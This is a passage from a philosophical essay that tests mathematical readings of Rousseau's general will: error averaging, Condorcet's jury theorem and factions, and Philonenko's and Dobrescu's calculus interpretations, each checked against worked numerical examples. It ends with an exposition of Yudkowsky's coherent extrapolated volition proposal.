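Suppose also that the errors average zero and are independent of one another. If each citizen is typically wrong by σ, the average is typically wrong by σ/√n. When μ is 50 and σ is 20, the average of 100 judgements is typically wrong by 2, and the average of 10,000 by 0.2.

Plamenatz's algebra had the same form, but it required us to know the common part before we could subtract the rest. Here nobody needs to know that the right figure is 50, because averaging the judgements brings the town close to it. This reading explains why large numbers matter and how the result can come from many small differences.

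This reading doesn't explain "the sum of the differences", however. If the differences are the errors, their sum is what the town wants to get rid of. Dobrescu claims that his own reading, which uses calculus, does better. The errors don't strictly cancel either. Their sum is typically 200 for 100 citizens and 2,000 for 10,000, so it grows more slowly than the number of citizens, and the average error shrinks.

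The model also implies that in a large assembly the sum of the citizens' judgements will nearly always point to the common interest. But Rousseau says there is often a great difference between the will of all and the general will. A defender of the model has to say that the two differ when the citizens' errors are not independent or lean to one side.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Assemblies usually vote yes or no instead of averaging figures. Suppose a law would benefit the town by 5, and each citizen's estimate of the benefit is typically wrong by 20. He votes for the law if his estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, he has about a 60 per cent chance of voting the right way.

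The jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785, gives the chance that a majority of such voters is right. *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of a family of results. Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, list its assumptions. There are exactly two options, one of them correct, and neither is more likely to be correct before the vote. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, the voters choose independently, and a simple majority decides. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

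P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly k of them are right. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. The majority is right 73.3 per cent of the time with nine such voters and about 98 per cent with 99.

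As long as p, a voter's chance of being right, is above one half, P, the majority's chance of being right, approaches certainty as the assembly grows. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* stresses that in a large body the average citizen need only do a little better than chance. With p = 0.51, the majority in an assembly of 99 voters is right about 58 per cent of the time, but in an assembly of 10,001 it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

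The theorem's assumptions also allow an exact cancellation. A vote for the law by someone with p = 0.6 multiplies the odds that the law is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a vote against divides them by 1.5. Opposing votes therefore cancel in pairs, leaving only the margin as evidence. Starting from even odds, if the law wins by m votes, the odds in its favour become 1.5ᵐ to 1. When we treated votes as wishes, pairing them off left only the wishes of the winning side, but when we treat them as evidence, the margin also gives the losers a reason to change their minds.

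A narrow defeat may give a voter little reason to think he was mistaken. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 50 to 49 puts the odds that the majority is right at 1.5 to 1, so a man on the losing side still has a 40 per cent chance of having been right. With a margin of 11 his chance is only about 1 per cent, which suits Rousseau's advice to require larger majorities for more important decisions. But Rousseau measures a majority by how close it comes to unanimity, whereas these odds depend only on the margin. Votes of 60 to 40 and 5,010 to 4,990 give the same odds. A sensible citizen would trust the second result less, because 10,000 people who were each right 60 per cent of the time would almost never divide so evenly.

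### From Barry to the exchange of 1989

Barry connected the theorem with majority judgements of the common good in *Political Argument* (1965). In *Rousseau's General Will* (1988), the political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld made the fullest case for applying it to Rousseau. They find three elements in his theory: there is a common good, citizens don't always judge it accurately, and when they try to identify it and vote accordingly, the assembly's vote is the most reliable way of finding it. They show that Condorcet's model shares these assumptions, and they use the theorem to explain Rousseau's fear of factions and his confidence in the assembly.

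This reading is attractive partly because it makes the general will less mysterious. *Political Discourse, Factions, and the General Will*, a later chapter on correlated voting, notes that critics had found the idea overly romantic or even mystical. On Grofman and Feld's account, a group can be wiser than its members for the same reason that averaging many rough measurements gives a better estimate than relying on one.

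The philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron replied the following year in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989). Estlund calls it indisputable that, as Grofman and Feld centrally claim, Rousseau's voters give an opinion about a fact that doesn't depend on their votes. He and Waldron argue about how much more of Rousseau the theorem can explain. In their answer, Grofman and Feld accept Runciman and Sen's cooperative solution as a plausible but incomplete account of the general will. They think citizens can also ask which system of rules is good in the abstract, without working out what each rule would do for them.

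Rousseau published *The Social Contract* 23 years before Condorcet published his *Essay*, which makes it harder to argue that Rousseau had the theorem in mind. Grofman and Feld had suggested that he might have learned of Condorcet's ideas from d'Alembert, a friend of both men, but Estlund points out that d'Alembert and Condorcet became associated only in 1765, three years after Rousseau's book appeared. Estlund thinks Rousseau probably influenced Condorcet instead. Rousseau's *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755) already implied that an assembled people could discover the general will and could also get it wrong, and Condorcet mentioned Rousseau with approval in notes he published no later than 1785.

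The theorem may still explain why something Rousseau believed is true, even if he couldn't have proved it. He could have known the general idea that chance errors even out, since Jacob Bernoulli had proved a version of it in a book published in 1713. But Rousseau never mentions chance in the passage, so at most he may have had a rough sense of the idea.

### What factions do to the calculation

Suppose the town has 99 citizens, each right 60 per cent of the time, and the members of each faction follow a leader who is no better a judge than they are.

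| How the 99 citizens vote | Chance that the assembly is right |
|---|---|
| Each for himself | 98% |
| In 33 factions of three | 88% |
| In three factions of 33 | 64.8% |
| With one faction in the majority | 60% |

An assembly divided into factions is only as reliable as one with a single voter per faction. This matches Rousseau's ranking, in which no factions is best, many equal factions is next, a few is worse, and one dominant faction is worst. In Runciman and Sen's model, by contrast, a faction that made its members contribute left everyone better off, and when votes expressed only wishes, 33 factions were no better than three.

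Rousseau's advice to keep factions equal also makes sense. An assembly of five nearly equal factions is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If one faction has 39 members and the other four have 15 each, the large one needs only one ally for a majority, and the figure drops to 63.6 per cent.

Estlund objects that much depends on how a faction decides. If each faction of 33 takes an internal vote on what is good for the whole town, it is right 88 per cent of the time, and the three together are right about 96 per cent of the time, so forming factions loses very little accuracy. He also wonders whether such factions might improve the result. Grofman and Feld answer that they cannot if every citizen is equally accurate, because no rule then beats a simple majority. They agree, however, that the loss can be small. The accuracy of nine voters falls only from 73.3 to 71.6 per cent when they divide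 into three groups that vote internally. In the worst case, two members control a group of three, which controls a group of five, which controls all nine, and the assembly is no more reliable than a single voter.

When citizens differ in accuracy, a faction can make the assembly more likely to decide correctly. Grofman and Feld consider nine voters, of whom three are right 90 per cent of the time and six are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority is right 91 per cent of the time. If the three better judges form a bloc with two of the others and the bloc follows its own majority, the figure rises to 94 per cent. The theorem therefore supports a warning against bad leaders and pyramids of influence, but not Rousseau's general preference for having no factions.

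Estlund thinks factions do harm mainly by changing the question their members answer. If a faction's will is general only for its members, as Rousseau says, they are presumably asking whether a law is good for the faction. Fifty-one fishermen might judge this correctly almost every time and still tell the town nothing about its common interest, so nobody can pool their votes with the others. This explains the harm better than a fall in the number of voters does, though Rousseau does complain that there are no longer as many voters as men.

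Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Factions in Rousseau's du contrat social and federal representation*, argue that the jury-theorem interpretation of the passage, though tempting, conflicts with crucial parts of the text. Reis (2022), in *Cooperação, competição e o processo legislativo*, explains the ban by how groups cooperate and compete and how this affects lawmaking, which requires no assumption about how accurately citizens judge.

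### Private interests as a source of error

Rousseau's sentence about pluses and minuses is about private wills and its footnote is about interests, but neither mentions mistakes. Estlund links interests to mistakes in a note, suggesting that people tend to err in the direction of their private interest and that, in a large assembly, others with opposite biases can outweigh these small errors. Waldron similarly describes voters as competent when they follow the parts of their interest that they share with everyone, and incompetent when they follow the rest. For example, a boat owner may sincerely believe that the town needs a bigger harbour than it does.

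The errors in the model then come from the private interests in Rousseau's text. This connects the ignorance at the start of the chapter with the self-interest in the next paragraph. The reader can also begin with "these same wills", as Rousseau instructs, because the private wills are already part of the judgements.

Interests, however, aren't scattered like errors of measurement. Suppose that 50 is the right amount to spend on the harbour, but the sixty farmers all think it is 20 and the forty fishermen all think it is 80. The average is 44, and it is still 44 in a town of 6,000 farmers and 4,000 fishermen. If the town votes on the amount, the farmers get their 20. Biases cancel when people's interests pull them evenly in all directions, but not when the town has a permanent majority with an interest of its own, which is when citizens most need to tell the general will from the will of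 all.

The d'Argenson footnote remains a problem even when the biases balance. If one man guesses too high and another too low, their average may be right, but they have not come to agree by opposing anyone, and they may still disagree as much as before.

### Errors that everyone shares

Rousseau says that the people are often deceived. If an orator leads every citizen to overestimate the harbour's value by 10, the average estimate will be 10 too high in an assembly of any size. This gives Rousseau's condition of adequate information a clear purpose, which it lacked when votes only recorded wishes.

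A weak tendency to make the same mistakes is enough to do damage. Suppose that each citizen is typically wrong by 20, as before, but that any two citizens' errors have a correlation of 0.04, perhaps because they hear the same rumours. The typical error of the average is then

20 × √((1 + 0.04(n − 1))/n)

For 100 citizens this is about 4.5 instead of 2. As n grows it approaches 20 × √0.04 = 4, the value for 25 fully independent citizens, so adding another ten thousand citizens would barely reduce it.

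*Pluralism and the General Will* (2019) finds two incompatible models for controlling factions in *The Social Contract*. The Spartan model removes differences between citizens through public education, while the Roman model places citizens in many overlapping electoral divisions. Spartan education might stop citizens from voting for their own group, but people with the same upbringing may also make the same errors. The Roman model seems better suited to a theory that needs errors to differ so that they can offset one another.

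### When more voters make things worse

If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three voters is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and one among 99 is right about 2 per cent of the time. This is the central point of Waldron's reply to Grofman and Feld. The theorem can explain Rousseau's confidence in the assembly only if he had a separate reason to think that citizens do better than chance.

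Condorcet thought that only prejudice could make someone do worse than a coin toss. He also thought that a very numerous assembly couldn't consist of very enlightened men, so enlarging an assembly might lower its members' average accuracy. If the town extends the vote from 99 citizens to 999 and average accuracy drops from 0.6 to 0.49, the assembly's reliability falls from about 98 per cent to about 26 per cent.

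Waldron doubts that Rousseau was as optimistic as Grofman and Feld suppose. In Book II, chapter 6, Rousseau asks how a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it could draw up a system of laws. These people are asking the right question, so telling them to think of the common good won't help. Waldron adds that larger states have more complicated problems, and that their citizens find it harder to tell which interests they share with others.

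Condorcet proposed to let an unenlightened people vote directly only on security, liberty and property, where each man can learn enough from his own interest. Rousseau's rule that the assembly should deal only with general laws, and leave particular cases to the government, may work similarly. Condorcet would also have let the people choose better judges than themselves to decide other matters. Rousseau refused to allow this and relied instead on the Legislator, but Waldron finds it hard to take so mythical a figure as a practical answer. Grofman and Feld think the limits on what people vote about are plausible, and they point out that both Rousseau and Condorcet thought it important to educate citizens. None of this shows that average accuracy is above one half. A supporter of the reading has to argue for that separately, and perhaps for each kind of question.

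### Discussion and independence

Waldron's preferred remedy is discussion, which he thinks is compatible with the theorem's requirement that votes be independent. He thinks that reading this requirement as a ban on citizens talking to one another confuses two senses of independence. If a man votes for a law because his neighbour is doing so, the town in effect loses an independent vote. But if the neighbour persuades him with a good argument, he becomes a better judge and can still cast his own vote. We should therefore measure voters' accuracy after the debate, just before the vote.

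Estlund also blames deference, not communication. He notes that Rousseau's claim that the result would always be good if the citizens didn't communicate doesn't imply that it would be bad if they did. Rousseau's *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764) supports both philosophers, since it treats deliberating, stating an opinion with reasons, and voting as three separate acts, and puts the statement of reasons before the vote. Grofman and Feld explain that they meant independence only in the technical sense that one voter's being right doesn't change the chance that another is right.

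Discussion can also break independence in that technical sense. Suppose that half of the town's debates raise every citizen's accuracy to 0.8, and that in the other half a misleading argument lowers it to 0.4. Average accuracy is then 0.6. The majority of the 99 citizens is almost certain to be right after a good debate and is right about 2 per cent of the time after a bad one, so overall it is right about 51 per cent of the time. Without any debate, if each citizen had an accuracy of 0.6, the majority would be right 98 per cent of the time. Waldron can correctly say that the theorem holds after each debate, but nobody in the assembly knows which sort of debate it has just had. Grofman and Feld remark that there is only limited evidence that discussion improves group decisions beyond the effect of numbers.

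### More than two proposals

The theorem covers a choice between two options. With three, the majorities may form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Grofman and Feld argue that this is less likely when people are judging the same thing. If A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, more voters should see that A is better than C than that A is better than B. When the margins follow this pattern, the majorities don't form a cycle.

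If the true order is A, B, C, as the majorities suggest, Condorcet's 81 voters don't fit the pattern. A should beat C by more than B does, but A beats C by 39 votes and B beats C by 57. Either the majority order is wrong or these voters aren't judging by a common standard, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

Estlund points out that citizens may have no common interest to find, a difficulty that better voting can't remove. The common interest presumably depends on each person's interests, and some sets of interests have nothing in common. Without a common interest, there is no correct answer for voters to misjudge. If no limit would be better for all three households at the well than having none, even an accurate vote could not find one.

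### What the voters declare

*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* rejects the jury-theorem reading on the grounds that, for Rousseau, the majority's opinion makes something the general will rather than merely being evidence of it. If so, there is no independent fact for the majority to be right or wrong about, and the theorem doesn't apply.

There is a good reply in Book IV, in the paragraph after the one about the mistaken voter. Rousseau says there that his argument assumes the majority still has the characteristics of the general will, and that once it doesn't, there is no freedom whichever side wins. He wouldn't need this condition if every majority settled what the general will was. The reply only partly defends the jury reading, because under the theorem a majority that meets the condition is highly reliable, whereas Rousseau seems to treat it as conclusive.

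Hatch uses the same paragraph against accounts that identify the general will with a voting procedure, but he also rejects the view that a vote is just a way to discover the common good. He sees the general will as a capacity that citizens share, like the ability of Supreme Court justices to decide cases, which no justice can exercise alone. Citizens need a conception of the common good, and they vote to decide together what to do about it.

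Hatch's view explains why Rousseau wants every citizen to take part, which the jury reading leaves puzzling. If voting is only a way to find the right answer, the town should use the most accurate method it can. Grofman and Feld cite a result that each vote should be weighted in proportion to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A citizen who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge should have more than five votes to the other's one. Rousseau says that power can pass to someone else but will cannot. On Hatch's view, an expert who decided for the citizens would be exercising his own will, however well he judged.

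*Three General Wills in Rousseau* stays closer to the idea of judgement. Canon argues that citizens declare whether a proposal is good for each of them, which is an easier question than which policy is best. A citizen's own interests help him answer it, because a law that is bad for him can't be good for each citizen. The vote then gives him new evidence, and he may revise his view of the common good when he sees how many people disagree with him.

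Yet Canon explains the pluses and minuses much as Barry does. Each citizen would like to use a new turnpike for free, but the others vote down every such proposal, which leaves only the wish for a fair division of the cost. Canon adds that the small differences lie in each citizen wanting the fair division chiefly for his own sake, and that these differences add up to the general will. Canon thinks real assemblies have to deliberate and vote because no citizen knows enough to do the calculation and no procedure could do it reliably. If that is right, Book IV describes a substitute for the cancelling in Book II, and the jury theorem is about the substitute.

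Scott also takes the result of a vote to be a declaration, in his case of the will each person has as a citizen who identifies with his fellow citizens. He allows that voters can be mistaken about their interest, but accuracy isn't what makes their will general. Ninety-nine visiting engineers, each right 60 per cent of the time about what is good for the town, could meet every assumption of the jury theorem, and their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The town might do well to take their advice, but it would still have to decide whether to make it law.

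## The reading through infinitesimal calculus

The French philosopher Alexis Philonenko thought that Rousseau's general will was made out of differences. If citizens' errors simply offset one another, the differences between their judgements are a nuisance that matters less as the assembly grows. In books of 1968 and 1984 and a dictionary article of 1986, which Dobrescu quotes at length, Philonenko argued that Rousseau's phrases "sum of the differences" and "small differences" come from the infinitesimal calculus, the branch of mathematics that works with quantities too small to measure.

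### Philonenko's curve

Suppose we want to know how steep the curve y = x² is at x = 3. Eighteenth-century mathematicians often treated a curve as many tiny straight lines. Let one of these lines run from x = 3 to x = 3 + dx, where dx is a tiny distance. It rises by (3 + dx)² − 9 = 6dx + dx², so its slope is 6 + dx. This is slightly wrong, because the curve isn't made of straight lines. The mathematicians then dropped the dx as infinitely small and got 6, which is exactly right. Philonenko quotes the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who explained that this omission corrects the false assumption.

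Philonenko reads Rousseau's cancelling as a compensation of this kind. The difference between two citizens is like one of the tiny lines, and the general will is an *integral*, the sum of infinitely many infinitely small quantities. He says the general will can't err because the pluses and minuses have cancelled in this integral. If parties form, the differences between citizens become few and large, and the method no longer works.

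The comparison is loose in two places. First, Lagrange's errors are steps in a calculation, and the mathematician corrects the first error by discarding something infinitely small. Rousseau's reader discards the pluses and minuses, and the general will results from the small differences that remain. Second, the errors of the tiny lines don't cancel, because each side of a polygon drawn inside a circle is shorter than the arc it replaces, so all the errors have the same sign. They only shrink as the number of sides grows. In a circle of radius 1, whose circumference is about 6.283, the polygon's perimeter is 6 with 6 sides, about 6.21 with 12 and about 6.282 with 96.

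In 1968 Philonenko put the idea more abstractly, borrowing from Martial Gueroult's account of substance in the philosophy of Leibniz, one of the inventors of the calculus. In the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the rule "add two" connects all the numbers but is neither one of them nor their sum. Philonenko thought that the general will connects the citizens' wills in the same way, while the will of all is only their sum. This is an attractive way to describe something that every citizen shares and no total would reveal. But if five citizens want to spend 10, 20, 30, 70 and 100 on the harbour, no rule stands out, and we could invent many that fit.

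Philonenko may not have intended anyone to calculate the sum. According to Dobrescu's *Démocratie arithmétique, démocratie algébrique* (2007), he regarded the mathematics as a guide for thinking about the general will rather than an account of its composition. He also wrote that nothing is harder than finding in Rousseau's text a way for the general will to take concrete form.

### What Rousseau knew of mathematics

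In *Les Confessions*, Rousseau recalls arriving at Chambéry in 1732, when he was twenty, and going to work on the royal land survey. A few years later he began educating himself. He learned geometry from a textbook by Bernard Lamy, which he preferred to Euclid, and went on to Lamy's algebra. He then read Charles-René Reyneau's *La science du calcul* and turned to the same author's *Analyse démontrée*, a calculus textbook that he says he barely skimmed. Lubet (2005) examines how the *Analyse* introduces the differential calculus and what results it gives in the integral calculus.

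He also says that he never got far enough to understand how algebra applies to geometry. Solving a geometrical problem with equations seemed to him like playing a tune by turning a crank. When he first worked out that the square of a + b is a² + 2ab + b², he refused to believe it until he had drawn the figure.

Philonenko's curve can at least be drawn, which may have appealed to Rousseau, who wanted to see the operation on the lines. But finding a curve's length from its equation clearly applies algebra to geometry. Rousseau was describing his twenties, and he could have learned more before he published *The Social Contract* at forty-nine. Dobrescu writes of Rousseau's well-known enthusiasm for mathematics, though he could have been enthusiastic and still known only a little.

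Rousseau's vocabulary is better evidence for this reading than his biography. In a 1693 letter to Newton, Leibniz described his method in terms of sums and differences. A difference in his calculus is the gap between successive values of a quantity. If Rousseau had this sense in mind, his differences would be between one citizen and his neighbour, and we would not need Bennett's guess that *différence* is an odd name for a private will. This sense would also explain why Rousseau wants the differences to be small and numerous.

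However, Rousseau writes only of "small" differences, never of infinitely small ones. Pluses and minuses also destroy one another in ordinary algebra, where a French pupil would say that +ab and −ab *se détruisent*, and Rousseau had studied algebra properly. He may have taken one phrase from algebra and another from a half-remembered page of Reyneau. Philonenko would then be right about some of the words, but there would be reason not to expect a worked-out method behind them.

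### Dobrescu's curve and its length

Dobrescu thinks there is a method. His article appeared in 2009, and the journal reprinted it in 2010 with corrections that had been left out of the first printing. He places the citizens along a horizontal axis, from a to b, and measures each one's interest on a vertical axis. Joining these points gives a curve, y = f(x), which is the will of all. He assumes the curve is continuous and always rises (or always falls), so no two citizens have the same interest.

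Next, he draws a short straight line from each citizen's point on the curve to his neighbour's. The line is the longest side of a right-angled triangle. One of the other sides, dy, is the difference between the two men's interests. The other, dx, is the difference between their places on the axis, which Dobrescu calls purely formal, since it records only that they are two people. By Pythagoras's theorem,

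difference between neighbours = √(dx² + dy²)

As the citizens become more numerous, the chain of short lines gets closer to the curve, and the sum of their lengths approaches the curve's own length:

L = ∫ √(1 + f′(x)²) dx, taken from a to b

Here f′(x) is the slope of the curve at x. This length, L, is Dobrescu's general will.

Suppose that the town must divide its budget between the harbour and the roads, and that the shares citizens want for the harbour run evenly from 0 to 1. If the horizontal axis also runs from 0 to 1, the curve is a straight diagonal line with a length of √2, or about 1.41. (This and the other numerical tests of the method are not Dobrescu's.)

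The length is still 1.41 if everyone wants 0.2 more for the harbour, because moving a curve up or down doesn't stretch it. The result therefore depends only on the citizens' differences, not on what they want in common. The chain of lines along this diagonal is also 1.41 long whether it joins two citizens or ten thousand. When interests rise unevenly, adding citizens does bring the chain closer to the curve, but Dobrescu doesn't explain why a more accurate length should produce a better law.

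In his thesis, Dobrescu had assigned the parts differently, with the general will as the curve itself and the will of all as the broken line. The geometry works equally well both ways, so we can't use it to decide which reading of Rousseau is right.

### How factions bend the line

When citizens join a faction, they adopt a single interest, so the differences between them fall to zero and their part of the curve becomes a flat line. A much longer line then joins this flat line to the next faction's. With two factions, Dobrescu says, one large difference replaces all the small ones, which is close to Rousseau's *une différence unique*. This is the best part of the reading because it connects the sum of the differences with the passage on factions, which few other readings do.

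The lengths fit Rousseau less well. Suppose 99 citizens have interests spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each faction adopts the interest of its middle member. The line, including its flat parts, has a length of 1.41 with no factions, 1.65 with three factions of 33, and 1.71 with 33 factions of three. Rousseau thought many small factions were better than a few large ones, but here the small factions move the length further from its proper value.

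If one faction has an absolute majority, Dobrescu counts only that faction's flat line, because its opinion wins whatever the others do. For a faction of 51, the line is about 0.51 long, far short of 1.41, so a dominant faction ranks worst. But this ranking comes from a rule Dobrescu adds to the geometry about who wins the vote.

### Signed and unsigned differences

There is a more direct way to add up differences. The five citizens who want to spend 10, 20, 30, 70 and 100 on the harbour have four differences between neighbours:

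(20 − 10) + (30 − 20) + (70 − 30) + (100 − 70) = 90

The 20, the 30 and the 70 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving 100 − 10. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Dobrescu noticed in his thesis that each citizen enters the calculation once with a plus and once with a minus, and connected this with the agreement and opposition in Rousseau's footnote.

This operation fits the wording of Rousseau's sentence more closely than any other, because the pluses and minuses cancel one another and leave a sum of differences. But that sum is only the gap between the two citizens who are furthest apart. It would still be 90 if the three in the middle had wanted 15, 16 and 17, and it would be zero if all five had wanted the same amount.

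Dobrescu's length avoids this result because squaring dx and dy makes every term positive, but that leaves no pluses and minuses to cancel. He says that Rousseau shifts from a mathematical sense of cancelling to an everyday one, impartiality. Rousseau may well have meant the everyday sense, but the length formula doesn't supply the mathematical one.

The sum of the unsigned differences also depends on the order of the citizens. It is 90 in the order above, but 260 in the order 10, 100, 20, 70, 30, where the differences are 90, 80, 50 and 40. Dobrescu's assumption that the curve always rises settles the order, but somebody then has to know every citizen's interest and sort the citizens by it before the calculation begins.

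### A formula for the general interest

A length of 1.41 doesn't tell the town how much to spend. To get an amount, Dobrescu starts with a town in which everybody has the same interest. The curve is flat, its length is b − a, and the general interest is simply the interest that everyone has. He then spreads the interests apart while keeping their average the same. The curve gets longer, and he raises the general interest in the same proportion:

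general interest = average interest × L/(b − a)

Dobrescu (2009), in the conference paper *Quatre approches épistémiques de la démocratie et la bonne algèbre de Rousseau*, defends this step by saying that the general interest depends on the differences between citizens as well as on their opinions, so it must change when the differences change. But this gives no reason for the general interest to rise rather than fall, or to change at the same rate as the length of a line.

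In the town with the harbour, the average share is 0.5, so the general interest is 0.5 × 1.41, or about 0.71 of the budget. The formula applies equally to the shares citizens want for the roads, which also run evenly from 0 to 1, so it gives the roads about 0.71 as well. Together, the harbour and the roads would take 141 per cent of the budget.

The result also changes with the unit of measurement, even though the citizen's wish does not. A citizen who wants half the budget wants the same amount whether it is expressed as five tenths or 50 hundredths.

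| Interests measured in | Average | Length of the curve | General interest, in whole budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budgets (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Tenths of the budget (0 to 10) | 5 | 10.05 | 5.0 |
| Hundredths of the budget (0 to 100) | 50 | 100.005 | 50.0 |

With the same citizens but measurements in tenths, the formula gives a harbour expenditure of five times the town's whole budget, although nobody wants to spend more than the whole budget. The problem comes from √(dx² + dy²), which combines a distance between people's places with a difference between their interests. These have no common unit, so we can make the formula give any amount above the average by choosing the units.

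The horizontal axis is just as arbitrary. If we keep the interests between 0 and 1 but number the citizens from 0 to 100, the curve is only 1.00005 times as long as the interval, and the general interest is almost exactly 0.5. Spacing citizens one unit apart seems the most natural choice, but in a large town their differences would then have almost no effect on the result.

Suppose half the citizens want nothing for the harbour and the other half want the whole budget. The average is still 0.5. In the original units, the curve runs flat, climbs almost straight up and runs flat again, so its length is close to 2 and the general interest is close to 1. A continuous, rising curve can come arbitrarily close to this shape, so Dobrescu's assumptions don't rule it out. A town divided into two opposed camps therefore has a greater general interest than one whose citizens differ by small degrees,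 which is very hard to reconcile with what Rousseau says about factions.

In a note to the conference paper, Dobrescu calls the exact number only illustrative and says that the true result should lie between the average interest and the sum of all the interests. The average is what citizens would get from a plain compromise, and he thinks the sum is more than any discussion could achieve. For 99 citizens who want half the budget on average, this range runs from half a budget to 49.5 budgets. The last row of the table falls outside this range.

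### Agreements in a chain

Dobrescu argues that an ordinary vote flattens the curve as a faction does, because it gathers people with different interests behind a few options. To make use of their small differences, citizens must do something other than vote. This conclusion is awkward for an interpretation of Rousseau, who in the same passage wants as many voters as there are men.

Dobrescu's alternative develops the d'Argenson footnote. The first and second citizens reach an agreement in opposition to the third. The second takes this agreement to the third, and the two agree in opposition to the fourth. The third then does the same with the fourth, and so on. At each step the agreement becomes more general and abstract, so that it can include the citizen whom the previous pair had opposed. Dobrescu compares the process to a snowball.

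Opposing a third person gives each pair a reason to settle, as in d'Argenson's example. Dobrescu says that everyone will have been this third person, but the first two citizens never are, and the last two have nobody left to oppose. His claim would be true only if the chain closed into a circle, with the last citizen next to the first, and on his curve these two differ the most.

The result can also depend on where the chain starts. If the five citizens with different plans for the harbour settle each disagreement by splitting the difference, the last person to join always gets half the weight. Starting from the lowest figure, they agree on 15, then 22.5, then 46.25, then about 73. Starting from the highest, they agree on 85, then 57.5, then 38.75, then about 24.

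Dobrescu would object that his citizens should look for a more general proposal, not haggle over a figure. This might work well when a broader rule is available, as when the three households at the well could move from "neither of us will let you take more" to a limit for everyone. For the harbour, though, the easiest way to include the next citizen is to make the proposal vaguer, until everyone agrees only that the town should spend a sensible amount.

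Dobrescu concedes that the procedure doesn't quite match the mathematics. The curve compares citizens two at a time, whereas the chain takes them three at a time, and he says the two methods are not guaranteed to give the same result. So even if the formula had worked, we couldn't use it to tell whether a town that followed the procedure had found its general interest.

### The comparison with Condorcet

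Dobrescu's boldest claim is that his method still brings an improvement in large assemblies whose members are right less than half the time on average, where the jury theorem counts against majority voting. He concludes that citizens who don't know how accurate they are should prefer his method to voting.

To compare the two, he puts the wrong and right answers on the same vertical scale as the citizens' estimates, with the right answer higher. A citizen's chance of voting correctly depends on how far their estimate is along the way from the wrong answer to the right one. Suppose the wrong answer is 0, the right answer is 1, and the estimates run evenly from 0 to 0.8. The average chance of being right is 0.4, so a large assembly chooses 0. Dobrescu's formula gives 0.4 × √(1 + 0.8²), or about 0.51, which is closer to the right answer than either the vote or the average estimate.

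However, 0.51 isn't an option when the question is whether to pass a law or convict a defendant. Other questions, such as how much of a harbour wall to build, can perhaps be answered with an amount, but then the choice of units matters again. Measured in tenths, the same estimates give about 3.2 on the original scale. This overshoots the right answer by 2.2, while the wrong answer misses it by only 1. Dobrescu allows that his result may exceed the right answer when average accuracy is above one half, but here it does so with an average of 0.4.

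He also argues that voting produces no gain for the group as a whole. If 550 of 1,000 voters choose the right answer, they do better than their original estimates, but the other 450 do worse by the same amount in total, so the group's total stays the same. His formula, by contrast, always raises the total. But Condorcet's theorem is about the chance that the assembly decides correctly, which doesn't require the total of the citizens' scores to rise.

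An image that Dobrescu takes from Estlund offers a better argument for using differences. Several blind people each touch a different part of an elephant. None of them could name the animal alone, and a vote on their first guesses would probably go wrong, but together they might work it out. Their differences help because each person knows something that the others don't. But they would have to describe what they felt and fit the parts together, and a formula that records only how much they differ would leave out what they felt.

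The improvement in Dobrescu's example depends on the right answer being at the top of the scale, because the formula always raises a positive average. Suppose the estimates still run from 0 to 0.8, but the right answer is 0 and the wrong one is 1. The average chance of being right is now 0.6, and a large assembly almost certainly chooses correctly. The formula still gives 0.51, which is further from the truth than the average estimate of 0.4. The citizens could correct this by reversing the scale, but they would first need to know which answer was right.

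## How coherent extrapolated volition combines wishes

To correct Dobrescu's formula, the citizens would first have to know which answer was right. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from a system that knows much more than the people it is meant to help. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it as a goal for an AI far more capable than any human. He wanted the AI to work out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought better, and to act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", instead of following people's orders or a list of moral principles written by its programmers.

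### From a choice to a volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him.

The AI would do something similar for everyone, modeling each person's mind and predicting what they would want if they learned more, thought for longer and became more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated volition.

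The AI also has to predict how people would influence one another, because Yudkowsky asks what we would want if we "had grown up farther together". Some disagreements may therefore disappear before the AI compares anyone's wishes.

Yudkowsky describes extrapolated volitions with three measures, which he calls ad hoc:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If the AI can say only that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition is spread.
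- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he wouldn't want the banana once he had it but would complain if he didn't get it.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now, and how shaky the steps leading to it are.

Fred's wish for box B is a short-distance volition, since he would agree with it as soon as somebody told him where the diamond was. He would need long education and argument to understand a medium-distance volition, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. A volition can be distant without being spread or muddled, because Fred's wiser self might predictably and consistently want something that makes no sense to him today.

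### Weighing agreement and disagreement

*Coherence* is strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that have little muddle or spread, provided strong disagreement doesn't counter it. It rises as more people actively agree and as they support their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition reduces it less.

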